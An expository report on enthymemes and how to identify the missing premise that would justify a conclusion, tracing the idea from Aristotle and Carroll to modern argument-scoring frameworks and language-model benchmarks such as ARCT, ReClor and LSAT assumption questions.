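# Can AI models name the missing premise that would justify a conclusion?

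## What a missing premise is and when one has been named

An enthymeme is an argument that leaves at least one premise, or its conclusion, unstated. Most everyday arguments are enthymemes, and they usually cause no trouble because the listener can supply the rest. They cause trouble when the conclusion depends on something the listener does not know. A missing premise is a statement or value that nobody has given and that would justify the conclusion or determine the answer if added. People now give many incomplete arguments and questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and a model that cannot tell what is missing has to guess or give up.

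Suppose someone asks a model whether the conclusion follows in the argument "Ravi took the 9:10 train, so he missed the start of the meeting". If the model just answers yes, it is guessing, because the argument doesn't give the length of the journey or the time of the meeting. The model might instead answer that there is not enough information to tell, which is true but would be equally true of countless other arguments. Declining in this way, without saying which fact is missing, is called generic abstention. Or the model might answer that the argument assumes that if Ravi took the 9:10, he missed the start. Adding this premise does make the conclusion follow, but the word "so" already implies it. A premise of this form, "if the stated premises hold, then the conclusion holds", is called a bridging conditional.

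A better answer is that the argument needs the 9:10 to arrive after the meeting starts, which the asker can check in a timetable. A model that names this premise but declines to give a verdict has made a specific abstention.

Nearly everyone would prefer the answer about the arrival time. But it is hard to explain why in terms a grader could apply, because logically the bridging conditional is just as good an answer, and in one respect a better one.

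### From Aristotle to argumentation schemes

Aristotle observed in the *Rhetoric* that speakers leave out premises their audience already knows. To show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown for a prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympics, because everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown. Hitchcock translates the passage in *The Problem of Missing Premisses* and points out that an enthymeme, for Aristotle, was reasoning from likelihoods or signs, which often left out a premise but didn't have to. The Stoics defined an enthymeme as an incomplete argument, and the European textbook tradition followed them. Hitchcock also sampled arguments from scholarly books and from callers to radio phone-in programmes, and found that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones.

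Much of the modern vocabulary comes from Robert Ennis, who in 1982 distinguished several things that people call "assumptions". Burke's *Unstated Premises* (1985) illustrates two of them with the argument that a glass of wine is not Port, because Port would taste sweet. The first, the back-up, is that Port is a sweet wine, which is a reason to believe the stated premise. The second, the gap-filler, is that the wine in the glass is not sweet, which supports the conclusion together with the stated premise. In this report, "missing premise" means a gap-filler.

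Ennis also distinguished used assumptions, which the arguer actually relied on, from needed assumptions, which the argument requires to be a good one. A claim about a used assumption is therefore a hypothesis about the arguer's mind. The two kinds can differ. Ravi's colleague, for example, may have inferred that he was late from her false belief that the 9:10 always breaks down, but the argument can still be repaired with the ordinary timetable. Someone who asks a model "what is this argument assuming?" may want either kind, so a fair test has to make clear which.

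When the text leaves the choice open, most writers appeal to the principle of charity. Hitchcock's rule in *Enthymematic Arguments* (1985) is to read an ambiguous passage in the way that makes its argument strongest. In *Argumentation schemes and enthymemes* (2005), Walton and Reed were concerned that a charitable reading of a weak argument can produce a straw man, an argument that its author never made. They rely on argumentation schemes, which are recurring forms of everyday reasoning, such as arguing from what an expert has said. An analyst can use a scheme to work out what kind of premise is missing. Walton, Reed and Macagno count this among the most valuable uses of schemes in *Schemes and Enthymemes* (2012).

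### The logic of the gap

Write G for the stated premises taken together and C for the conclusion. Suppose that G does not entail C, so that G could be true and C false. The task is to find a premise P that meets three conditions:

1. G and P together entail C.
2. P is consistent with G.
3. P alone does not entail C.

The first condition makes P a sufficient premise. The other two rule out premises that are sufficient only trivially. Without the consistency condition, "Ravi did not take the 9:10" would qualify, since a contradiction entails everything in classical logic. Without the last condition, the conclusion "Ravi missed the start" would qualify as its own premise.

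The bridging conditional, "if G then C", is sufficient because G and "if G then C" yield C in one step. It is also no stronger than any other sufficient premise. Suppose P is any sufficient premise, so that G and P entail C. Then whenever P is true, either G is false or C is true. This is what "if G then C" means when logicians read it as a material conditional, so P entails "if G then C". Miller (2019), in *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions*, states that for any invalid argument, the conditional is the logically weakest addition that makes it valid.

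The bridging conditional nearly always satisfies the other two conditions as well. It is consistent with G unless G already rules C out. It entails C by itself only if "not G" entails C, which would be strange in an argument that offers G as support for C. So for any argument a person is likely to encounter, an answer can satisfy all the logical conditions and still carry no information. One can produce such an answer by copying the premise and the conclusion into a template, without understanding anything about trains or meetings.

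The conditions also admit worse candidates. Burke notes that infinitely many remain even if the stated premise must keep its role in the argument. Burke constructs them by joining the denial of the premises, with an "or", to any statement that entails the conclusion. For example, "Either Ravi did not take the 9:10, or he missed the start and the moon was full" satisfies all three conditions.

Logicians and computer scientists still standardly illustrate a completed argument with a bare conditional. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) start with a forecast of rain and the conclusion that you should take an umbrella, then add the premise "if the forecast is rain, take an umbrella". They then ask a language model for one to three intermediate statements, because a purely symbolic method can find only premises that are already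 in its store of formulas.

### Relevance, plausibility, generality and the rest

Writers on argument have proposed further conditions, but much of the literature shows that one or another of them does not exclude the bridging conditional.

Relevance is the easiest requirement to motivate. Hitchcock's example in the 1985 article is "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia". The bridging conditional is true, at least as a material conditional, but the only way to show this is to show that Ulan Bator is the capital, so the argument is circular. Hitchcock requires the premises and conclusion to share at least one expression with content, such as a name or a description. This rules out the Ulan Bator case but does not rule out Ravi's bridging conditional, since both halves are about Ravi.

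Choosing the most plausible gap-filler available, as Ennis wanted a generous analyst to do, leads to emptier answers. Burke's objection, which I think most readers will find decisive, is that someone who has noticed that P entails Q cannot reasonably find P more plausible than Q. Probability theory has the same rule, that a statement is never more probable than what it entails. Every sufficient premise entails the bridging conditional, so the bridging conditional is always at least as plausible as its rivals.

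Hitchcock once proposed that the added premise should be testable, and argued that the bare conditional usually is not. Burke replies that it is, because "If Ravi took the 9:10, he missed the start" amounts to "either he did not take it or he missed the start", and one can check both parts. But checking the conditional is never any easier than checking the original inference, and that seems to be the real complaint. A useful premise gives the asker something new to check.

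A general premise does better than a conditional about Ravi alone, because other people's cases bear on it. In *Enthymematic Arguments* Hitchcock proposes that the assumption behind an enthymeme is a universal version of its bridging conditional, made by putting a variable in place of whatever the premise and conclusion share. In this example, the assumption is that anyone who took the 9:10 missed the start of the meeting. If Meera took the same train and was in her seat when the meeting opened, that assumption is false, but the conditional about Ravi is unaffected. Burke is not convinced that a missing premise has to be general. If someone refutes the general claim, the narrow one may still be true, and a critic who wants to assess the strongest form of the argument has to use the narrow one.

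Unlike the answer about the timetable, even the general version gives no reason why people on the 9:10 should be late. The Doreius argument is similar. Generalising over Doreius gives "anyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest", but Aristotle's own missing premise was that the Olympics are a crowned contest. His premise is logically stronger, because the general statement could be true for some other reason, for instance if the Olympics admitted only athletes who had already won a crown elsewhere. Hitchcock describes Aristotle's premise as the most obvious backing for the general one. The specific fact that a reader wants is often a little stronger than the argument strictly needs, because it includes the explanation.

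An answer should also be minimal, meaning that every part of it is needed to reach the conclusion. "The 9:10 arrives at 9:40, the meeting began at 9:30, and the carriages are blue" is sufficient, but a grader should mark it down for including the color of the carriages. Minimal can't mean "as weak as possible", because the weakest sufficient premise is the bridging conditional.

Burke names an unstated premise only when he accepts it himself, because the purpose of naming it is to show why the inference is a good one. If he found no acceptable premise, he would criticise the inference directly. The same article gives the example of Sherlock Holmes jumping from a small clue to a startling conclusion. The conditional linking the two seems implausible to the listener until Holmes mentions a further fact that makes it obvious. The conditional is the safer claim in the long run, but it doesn't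 help a listener who lacks that fact. It is probably better to judge a model's answer by whether it helps a person who does not yet see why the conclusion should follow.

### Why adding conditionals settles nothing

Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows how someone who relies on bridging conditionals to win an argument can be asked for one after another. The Tortoise takes two steps from a proof in Euclid and has Achilles write them in his notebook: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion (Z) is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise then plays a reader who accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It agrees and has him write C down,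 but still does not accept Z. Achilles thinks that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z, but that is another conditional, (D), and the Tortoise asks him to write it down too.

By step (E) of Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise is repeating his objection: "Until I've granted that, of course I needn't grant Z". The narrator returns some months later to find Achilles still writing, with a thousand and one steps down and millions to come. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction to the dialogue also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers now treat it as a classic.

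The usual lesson of Carroll's dialogue is that a reasoner has to draw the inference, and adding another premise cannot replace that step. A and B already entail Z, so no premise was missing and Achilles could not help by adding one. Ravi's argument is different because the asker lacks a fact about trains. Yet adding the bridging conditional repeats what Achilles did, which was to give the doubter another sentence to accept. A doubter who did not see why Ravi's train made him late will not see why the conditional is true.

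Some philosophers conclude that ordinary arguments do not have missing premises. Hitchcock reached this view partly by introspection. He had once reasoned to himself that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, and he had no sense of having left anything out. On this view, a rule of inference connects the premise to the conclusion. Stephen Toulmin called such a rule a warrant, and *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) describes it as a general rule that licenses the step from grounds of a certain kind to a corresponding claim. Evaluating an argument then means looking for a counterexample to the rule, which is a case with the same pattern, true premises and a false conclusion.

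This is a serious objection to a theory of how people reason, but it matters less for the practical task. A person who does not know that the 9:10 gets in after the meeting starts cannot tell if Ravi was late, regardless of whether we call that a premise or the ground for a rule. A reply that mentions it tells that person what to check.

### Sufficient, necessary and merely supporting premises

A sufficient premise guarantees the conclusion when added to the stated premises. A necessary premise is one the argument fails without, though adding it may not be enough. "The meeting did not wait for Ravi" is necessary, since if it had waited he would not have missed the start. It is not sufficient, because he might have arrived early. "The 9:10 arrives at 9:40 and the meeting began at 9:30" is sufficient but not necessary, since the conclusion would also follow if the train arrived at 9:41. If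 the model had replied with either premise, it would have said something true about the argument, but the two replies would help the asker in different ways.

Necessary premises can be as trivial as sufficient ones. Burke points out that infinitely many things must be true for an inference to be justified, including that at least one thing exists that is either an inference or a polar bear. Stephen Norris and Ennis held that no unstated assumption is logically necessary to an argument, and advised test-writers: "So do not ask for them." *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) disagrees. It notes that the LSAT and the GRE, the American entrance tests for law and graduate schools, expect candidates to identify necessary assumptions, and it proposes criteria for doing so.

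Some critical-thinking textbooks teach a "negative test", based roughly on the hope that only one premise will be both sufficient and necessary. The test is to deny the proposed assumption, keep the stated premises, and see whether the conclusion turns false. In symbols, G and not-P should entail not-C. In Ravi's case, the exact timetable fails because it is too specific. The comparison, that the train got in after the meeting began, passes if one ignores the walk from the station. A stricter version also requires that not-P does not entail not-C without G. This finally excludes the bridging conditional, which can be false only if C is false.

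Miller shows that the stricter test only appears to succeed. The biconditional "Ravi took the 9:10 if and only if he missed the start" passes every condition of the test but is no more informative than the conditional it replaces. Except in extreme cases, other premises also pass, some logically stronger than the biconditional and some weaker. So requiring a premise to be necessary as well as sufficient does not single out one premise or exclude uninformative ones.

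Requiring entailment may be too strict. A late train does not strictly prove that Ravi missed the start, since he could have joined by phone from his seat. Burke notes that some writers require only that the added premise strengthen the inference. "The 9:10 usually gets in after half past nine" does that, and many people would accept it. Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Enthymemes, Argumentation Schemes and Topics*, read Aristotle's own enthymemes as defeasible arguments, which hold until someone finds a reason to withdraw them.

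David and Hunter (2025), in *A Logic-based Framework for Decoding Enthymemes in Argument Maps*, formalise this by representing unstated premises as default rules. A default rule has a precondition, a justification and a consequent. The consequent follows if the precondition holds and nothing shows the justification to be false. In Ravi's case, the precondition would be that he was on the train when the meeting began, the justification that he was attending in person, and the consequent that he missed the start. Learning that he had dialled in would block the rule, so the conclusion would no longer follow. David and Hunter call an argument valid when its stated claims follow from its stated premises and its defaults, and minimal when no smaller set of defaults would be enough. Their framework also covers arguments whose claims are partly unstated.

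A missing fact is also different from ambiguous wording. "The 9:10 train" could mean the train that leaves at 9:10 or the one due in at 9:10. If the meeting began at 9:30, whether Ravi was late may depend on which one the speaker meant. A timetable can't settle that, so the model has to ask the speaker. A model that asks for the arrival time has assumed one reading. If it instead asks "do you mean the 9:10 departure?", it has found a real problem, but not a missing premise about the journey. Both replies are useful, but a grader who treats them as the same won't know which ability the test measured.

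### Why several answers can be right

Suppose the grader has excluded bridging conditionals, idle additions and full moons. There will often still be more than one good answer.

Some candidates for the missing premise differ only in strength. There is usually an intermediate premise between a specific one and the weakest that would suffice. For example, "the 9:10 got in at least five minutes after the meeting began" is weaker than "the 9:10 arrives at 9:40 and the meeting began at 9:30" but stronger than "the 9:10 got in after the meeting began". Hitchcock's example in *The Problem of Missing Premisses* is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The argument could assume something about all recreational drugs or about all activities. On the wider reading, a critic can object that driving without a seat belt is no more dangerous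 than hang-gliding. Hitchcock thinks that objection is unfair and would restrict the assumption to recreational drugs, but the restriction comes from a sense of what the argument is about, since its wording allows both readings.

Other premises involve different facts. Ravi would also have missed the start if the 9:10 ran only to the next town or broke down on the way, or if the meeting began at nine. Each of these would complete the argument once the details were filled in.

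Context limits which premises could plausibly fill the gap in an argument. Ennis, a passenger in a rented car, once argued that the driver should turn right because the sign for Chicago pointed right. They were going to Detroit airport, but the advice was sensible because both men knew which motorway they were on and which one they needed. Without those two facts, the inference is bizarre, and a stranger could supply any of several wrong premises without making an error of logic. A model faces roughly the same difficulty when a user gives it the argument but not the situation. A test that accepts only one answer will therefore mark some good replies wrong, unless each problem has a single withheld variable that settles the answer.

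### Scoring a completed argument

If logic leaves many candidates standing, perhaps one can rank them. Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, in *An Axiomatic Study of a Modular Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding*, a 2025 conference paper, offer what they describe as the first formal framework for doing so. They call the completed argument a decoding, and a decoding may drop stated premises as well as add new ones. Every formula carries a weight between 0 and 1 for how reliable it is. Six measures then score the decoding:

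- inference: whether the premises entail the claim;
- weighting: whether the premises are as strong as the claim, and no stronger;
- minimality: whether any premises are idle;
- coherence: whether the premises are consistent, with each other or also with the original argument;
- similarity: how much of the original the decoding keeps and how little it adds;
- granularity: how brief the decoding is, or how detailed, as the user prefers.

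Their running example is an enthymeme about Bob. He is wealthy, he is a researcher, he makes people happy and the people around him seem to love him, so he is often happy. One decoding keeps only the premise that Bob is a researcher and adds that researchers are often happy. Another keeps the premise that he gives and receives love and adds that doing so makes people happy. The last keeps the premise that he is wealthy and adds that wealthy people are generally happy, but it contradicts the original by denying that Bob is a researcher.

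| Measure | Research | Love | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighting | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Minimality | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coherence with the original | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Similarity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Conciseness | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the six | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.569 |
| Product of the six | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.010 |

Averaging the scores puts research first. Multiplying the same scores puts love first, because a product punishes the research decoding's low similarity score more heavily. Ben-Naim and colleagues also prove that the demands behind the six measures conflict, since a measure that responds strictly to one criterion cannot satisfy the requirements set for any other. Their design is therefore modular, and the user chooses the measures and how to combine them. A user might require coherence for a scientific argument but not for a political one.

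The paper is a work of mathematics. It sets the weights in the Bob example by hand, does not compare the scores with human judgments, and treats the translation of ordinary language into logic as an unsolved problem. Another difficulty is that its measures favor the bridging conditional over a more detailed decoding of the Ravi example. The detailed decoding adds two steps, that if Ravi took the 9:10 he arrived after the start, and that if he arrived after the start he missed it. With every formula given a weight of 1, both decodings get full marks for inference, weighting, minimality and coherence. The bridging conditional scores higher on similarity (1/2 to 1/3), because it adds less, and on conciseness (1/3 to 1/4), so its average is 0.81 against 0.76. Replacing conciseness with the measure that rewards detail narrows the gap to 0.86 against 0.85, but the bridging conditional still scores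 higher.

None of the six criteria requires the added premise to be informative. The framework allows further criteria, and anyone using it to grade a model's answers would have to add this one. It would be hard to define in logic alone, because whether a premise is informative depends on what the reader already knows.

### Noticing, naming and acting

A model's ability to "handle missing information" can refer to at least three abilities: noticing that something is missing, naming what is missing, and acting on that knowledge by asking for the fact, looking it up, or giving an answer that allows for the gap.

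Generic abstention on Ravi's argument is weak evidence of noticing, because a model might have learned to say "there is not enough information" whenever a question looks like a trick. One check is to add the arrival time and the meeting time to the question; a model that still abstains had not noticed a specific gap. The bridging conditional is hardly better evidence, since a model could produce it for any argument, including a complete one. Mentioning the arrival time is evidence of naming. It usually implies noticing too, but the question "what is missing here?" already reveals that something is missing, so a model asked it may find the right fact even if it would not have noticed the gap unprompted.

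Acting on a missing premise is separate from naming it. A model can observe that the conclusion depends on when the train gets in, and still conclude that Ravi was late. It can also act sensibly without a full diagnosis, for example by asking the user to say more about the journey. Once it has named the missing fact, it can ask, "When does the 9:10 arrive, and when did the meeting start?" If it has access to a timetable, it can look up the arrival time and ask only about the meeting. Or it can answer conditionally that Ravi missed the start if the train got in after the meeting began, and that otherwise the argument gives no reason to think he did. The best choice depends on how much trouble a question causes the user and how serious a wrong answer would be.

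## Tests that offer candidate premises to choose from

The simplest way to test whether a model can find a missing premise is to show it an argument and have it choose the premise from a short list. A program can mark the answers, and the baseline is random guessing, which would get half the items right with two candidates and a quarter with four. Multiple choice also works when an argument has several acceptable completions, as most do, because the test-writer only has to make sure that one option on the list is better than the rest.

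### Choosing between two opposed warrants

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) presents an early test of this kind, built from readers' comments on the *New York Times* debate pages. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, only one of which connects the reason to the claim. The paper uses "warrant" loosely, and many of its warrants are plain facts rather than rules of inference.

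A multiple-choice test needs plausible wrong answers, and Habernal and colleagues got them by having crowdworkers argue for the other side. One commenter wanted to make declawing cats illegal because cats need their claws for defense and instinct. Workers first explained how the same reason could support keeping it legal, for example because most house cats don't face enemies. Workers then changed as little of that explanation as possible to make it support the commenter again, which gave "most house cats face enemies". The model has to pick this sentence over the earlier one. Unlike a bridging conditional, it gives a doubter something to check, namely whether house cats really do face enemies.

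This method only works when a reason could support either side, which excludes reasons that already contain the arguer's position. The researchers started with 5,000 comments and ended with 1,970 items, each an argument with one missing premise that a worker could reverse. On a sample of 100 test items, 173 people averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference. The best neural network scored 56.0%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

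### How cue words produced a high score

Two years later, Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, on the same items. Its best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao were suspicious of this result because the items require world knowledge that nobody had given the model.

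Niven and Kao then gave BERT only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, and it still reached 71% accuracy. The strongest clue they found was the word "not". It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and in those items the warrant containing it was correct 61% of the time. Niven and Kao attribute the remaining six points to clues that combine the warrants with the reason (four points) or with the claim (two points). This breakdown is rough because it combines the best scores from separate runs.

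Their second test is more convincing. For every item, they added a mirrored version that negates the claim, so that the other warrant is correct. In one original item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people can choose not to use it, and the correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. In the mirrored item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each pair of warrants appears twice with opposite answers, so any rule that ignores the claim gets exactly half of the items right. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its mean and median were about 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

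Both results are old, and BERT was far weaker than current models, so its failure doesn't show what they can do. But researchers still use the original items, which still have the same flaw. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 argumentation tasks for language models, includes the dataset both for choosing a warrant and for writing one. Anyone who reports a high score on the original choice task still has to rule out the possibility that the model relied on cue words.

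### Necessary and sufficient assumptions in admission tests

The LSAT and the GMAT, the American entrance test for business schools, have long included questions about missing premises, and their professional writers put more care into the wrong options. Necessary-assumption questions ask for a premise the argument needs, and sufficient-assumption questions ask for one that would guarantee the conclusion. According to BARBRI's *Understanding Justify the Conclusion/Sufficient Assumption LR Questions*, one widely used test-preparation system calls the sufficient kind "Justify the Conclusion" and the necessary kind "Assumption".

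The same argument and options can serve for a question of each kind. Suppose the argument is "The town pool loses money every winter, so the council should close it in winter", and the options are:

- A. Closing the pool in winter would save the council money.
- B. The pool makes a profit in summer.
- C. More people swim in summer than in winter.
- D. The council should close any facility during a season in which it loses money.

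The answer is A if the question is which assumption the argument requires, and D if it is which assumption would make the conclusion follow. Option A doesn't guarantee the conclusion, because the council might think winter swimming is worth the cost. Option D does guarantee it, but the argument doesn't need such a sweeping rule.

Students learn to check whether an assumption is necessary with the negation test, in which they deny the option and see whether the argument still holds. Denying A means supposing that closing the pool would save nothing, for example because the heating contract and the salaries run all year. The winter losses would then be no reason to close it, so A is necessary. Denying D means saying that the council should keep at least one facility open through a losing season. That facility might be the library, so the argument for closing the pool still holds and D is not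 necessary. The most common mistake is to replace D with its opposite, that the council should never close anything that loses money, which would defeat the argument and make D look necessary. Drawing on experience teaching the LSAT, Gentry writes in *Three Guidelines to the Logical Reasoning Negation Test* that students readily accept the idea but get stuck on applying it.

LSAT Blog's *why the difference between LSAT assumption Qs matters* (2020) explains that the test works for necessary assumptions but not for sufficient ones, because if one sufficient assumption is false, another may still guarantee the conclusion. The exam version is also less strict than the textbooks' "negative test", which requires the conclusion to become false. It requires only that the stated reason no longer support the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, since the council might have another good reason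 to close the pool even if closing it saved nothing.

Other exams offer one candidate premise at a time. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of how well people catch errors in model answers, uses items from the Watson-Glaser critical-thinking test, in which test-takers judge whether a proposed assumption is necessary. In one answer from the study, the model uses the negation test without naming it, rejecting a proposed assumption about the history of free speech on the grounds that the original statement could be true even if the assumption were false.

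### ReClor and the reasons behind each option

In *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) turned such exam questions into a benchmark of 6,138 items, most of them from real LSAT and GMAT papers. They deleted one wrong option from each, leaving four. They sorted the 1,000 test items into 17 question types. Questions about necessary assumptions make up 11.4% of the test items, and questions about sufficient assumptions make up 3.0%. The other types include finding a flaw, strengthening or weakening an argument, and identifying its main point.

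Their sample items show that the two kinds of assumption question can have quite different premises as correct answers. The necessary-assumption sample argues that slash-and-burn farming will eventually wipe out tropical forests for good, and the correct option is that the forests don't regenerate well enough after clearing, which an ecologist could check. In the sufficient-assumption sample, a geologist argues that an earthquake-forecasting method is unlikely to be useful because its predictions are too vague to separate a faint tremor from a damaging quake. The correct option is that no method is likely to be useful unless it always separates the two. This is close to a general bridging conditional, as is option D in the pool example. A model could do well on such questions by looking for the option that joins the premise's words to the conclusion's.

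The answer options that exam-writers produce also contain clues. Yu and colleagues trained several models on the options without the argument or the question, and the models scored about 42% to 43%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then labelled 440 test items "easy" because at least one of five models had got them right from the options alone in all four of its training runs. The best model in the study, which had first been trained on school English exams, scored 78.9% on the easy items and 54.3% on the other 560. A small group of graduate students did worse on the easy items (57.1%) than on the others (67.2%).

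A model can also pick the right option without knowing what is wrong with the others. Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, tested for this by asking crowdworkers to write why each option in a ReClor item was right or wrong, then turning these reasons into 3,003 multiple-choice questions. In one necessary-assumption item, a town council argues that renaming the town will attract tourists and bring immediate financial benefits. One wrong option is that the town can cheaply improve its tourist facilities. The reason for rejecting it is that the town could profit from the new name without building any.

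On questions about why the right option was right, the best model scored 90.0%, against 93.0% for people. On questions about why a wrong option was wrong, the best model scored 59.1%, against 78.9% for people. Negatives in the wording of the second group might have caused some of the difficulty. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore dropped those questions and gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, the simpler task of matching each option to its reason. It scored 89.7% for right options and 31.5% for wrong ones. When none of the listed reasons was correct, InstructGPT chose "None of the above choices" only 32.0% of the time.

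In the study's comparison of question types, InstructGPT was less accurate on items about sufficient assumptions. This is weak evidence that such assumptions are harder to find, because Kawabata and Sugawara saw no significant differences between types, and the scores are for their new questions about reasons, not the original assumption questions.

### Near-perfect scores on the LSAT

The best models have since reached perfect or near-perfect scores on the exam itself. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the official LSAT from April 2025, which the test's administrators released after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 missed one of the 77 questions, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking missed none. On 1,037 questions from ten older tests, five of the six frontier models scored above 97%. The sixth scored 93.2%, and two much smaller models scored 56.7% and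 63.2%.

The older questions may have been in the training data, but the frontier models did about as well on the new test, so memorization probably explains little of the result. Shuffling the options made no significant difference. Ku did not test the models on the options alone, but clues in the options took earlier models to only 43% on ReClor, so they are unlikely to account for 98%. Turning off the reasoning that a model writes before it answers lowered GPT-5's score on the official test from 98.7% to 93.5%, and Claude Opus 4's from 98.7% to 90.9%.

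Ku reports separate scores only for logical reasoning and reading comprehension, not for assumption questions. GPT-5 got 99.1% of the 633 older logical-reasoning questions right, missing about six. If assumption questions are as common there as in ReClor, there were about 90 of them. As a rough lower limit, GPT-5 would have answered about 93% of these correctly if all six errors were on assumption questions. Its accuracy on sufficient-assumption questions alone could be lower, because all six errors could fall among only about 19 questions.

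Ku reproduces the models' reasoning for only one item, a sufficient-assumption question. In it, a researcher argues that Massachusetts in 1690 was not the first government outside China to issue paper currency, because New France had paid its soldiers in playing cards in 1685. The missing premise is that the cards were made of paper. All six frontier models chose it, and neither small model did. However, several of the frontier models described it as a necessary assumption, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed its choice with the negation test, which is the wrong test for this kind of question. The mistake didn't lead to a wrong answer here because the premise is both necessary and sufficient, but a model that mixed up the two kinds in the pool example would pick the wrong option.

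### Recognising a premise and naming one

These tests are useful because the scores don't depend on a grader's taste, people can take the same test, and researchers can look for shortcuts by hiding the argument or reversing the claim. A current model that gets nearly every LSAT question right can very probably distinguish a premise an argument needs from one it doesn't.

Choosing a premise from a list is still much less than naming it unaided, because the model doesn't have to notice the gap or put the premise into words. The negation test can show that the pool argument depends on closure saving money, but only after someone has thought to ask whether it would, and in an exam the test-writer has already done that. QuestBench, which withholds one fact from a problem and has models choose which question to ask, gives the same kind of help.

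The reasoning in Ku's example contains something like naming the premise. Before DeepSeek-R1 went through the options one by one, it wrote that the cards must count as paper currency. But the options were already in its prompt, so it may have worked backwards from them. Hiding them until the model had written its own premise would show whether it needs them. Chakrabarty, Trivedi and Muresan (2021), in *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models*, had a model write premises for arguments from the Habernal dataset. Crowdworkers judged 58% of a sample plausible, though that model is also old.

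Recent evidence from a different task suggests that models often leave assumptions out when nobody asks for them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines how models build tools that predict a person's risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In one condition, models were told to train the tool only on people who had received no intervention. This gives the right predictions only under certain assumptions. One, conditional ignorability, is that among people with similar records, whether someone received the intervention was unrelated to how they would have fared without it. An initial set of models named at least one such assumption in 2.4% of the responses that followed the right procedure, and a set of frontier models did so in 21.1%. The task is too unlike the LSAT for a direct comparison, and the low rates may reflect habit more than inability. Claude Opus 5.5 named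 an assumption in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses, more than all the other frontier models in that setting combined.

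## Reconstructing the unstated premises of human arguments

Argument mining uses software to find arguments in ordinary text and work out which parts support or attack others. Researchers in this field usually split the problem of missing premises into two tasks. Detection means finding where an argument lacks a premise, and reconstruction means writing that premise. Reconstruction is closer to what a helpful assistant does than a multiple-choice test is.

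A premise that a model writes itself is also much harder to grade, because the grader needs something to compare it with. Researchers have used a premise that a person wrote for the same argument, a sentence deleted from the original text, a formal proof, and a reviewed list of premises from an encyclopedia article.

### Learning from stories and deleted sentences

Chakrabarty and colleagues were among the first to have a model write the missing premise. Habernal and colleagues' dataset was too small to train a text generator, so Chakrabarty and colleagues trained BART, a language model of the time, on about 50,000 examples from short stories. Each example gives a beginning and an ending, and the model learns to write what happened in between. In one, Amy looks through her mother's old scrapbooks and realizes that her mother once dated her history professor. The missing event is that Amy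 found pictures of the two together. Similarly, a missing premise often explains a step in an argument that would otherwise be puzzling.

They also gave BART a separate commonsense model's guesses about what the person in the first sentence wanted, such as "to find something" in Amy's case. Across three collections of arguments, crowdworkers judged 56% to 66% of the resulting premises plausible, compared with 38% to 50% without the guesses.

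Stahl, Düsterhus and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, addressed the shortage of data by creating the gaps themselves. They took essays by learners of English, kept the better ones, and used a program to delete one sentence from a paragraph. The program gave priority to sentences that were central to the essay and that raised its quality according to an automatic scorer, and it avoided deletions that left an obvious jump in the text. From a paragraph on banning smoking in restaurants, it removed "Smoking is not healthy to anyone." The resulting dataset has 40,089 examples, including 17,762 with a gap, for which the deleted sentence is the reference answer.

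DeBERTa, a small model, predicted whether a sentence was missing at a marked position. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering "no gap". Of the gaps it reported, 73% were real (precision), and it found 64% of the real gaps (recall). The harmonic mean of the two (F1) was 0.68. When reconstructing the deleted sentences, BART reproduced only about a fifth of their words.

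Both models are long out of date, and the corpus has weaknesses that a better model would not fix. Five people compared 200 original paragraphs with the shortened versions. They found the shortened argument less sufficient in 61% of cases, equally sufficient in 29% and more sufficient in 10%, so about four deletions in ten did not weaken the argument. More than a third of the deleted sentences were claims rather than premises.

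### Deletion on a larger scale

*Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) used seven collections of arguments that people had already divided into premises and conclusions. The sources included student essays, medical abstracts, American presidential debates and a British political talk show. The researchers removed one or two parts of an argument and asked models to pick them out from five options, which gave 112,212 questions. In some questions, the missing part is a linked premise, which supports the conclusion only together with another premise and is a gap-filler in Ennis's sense. In others, it is an independent reason. Half of the sixteen question types ask for a conclusion.

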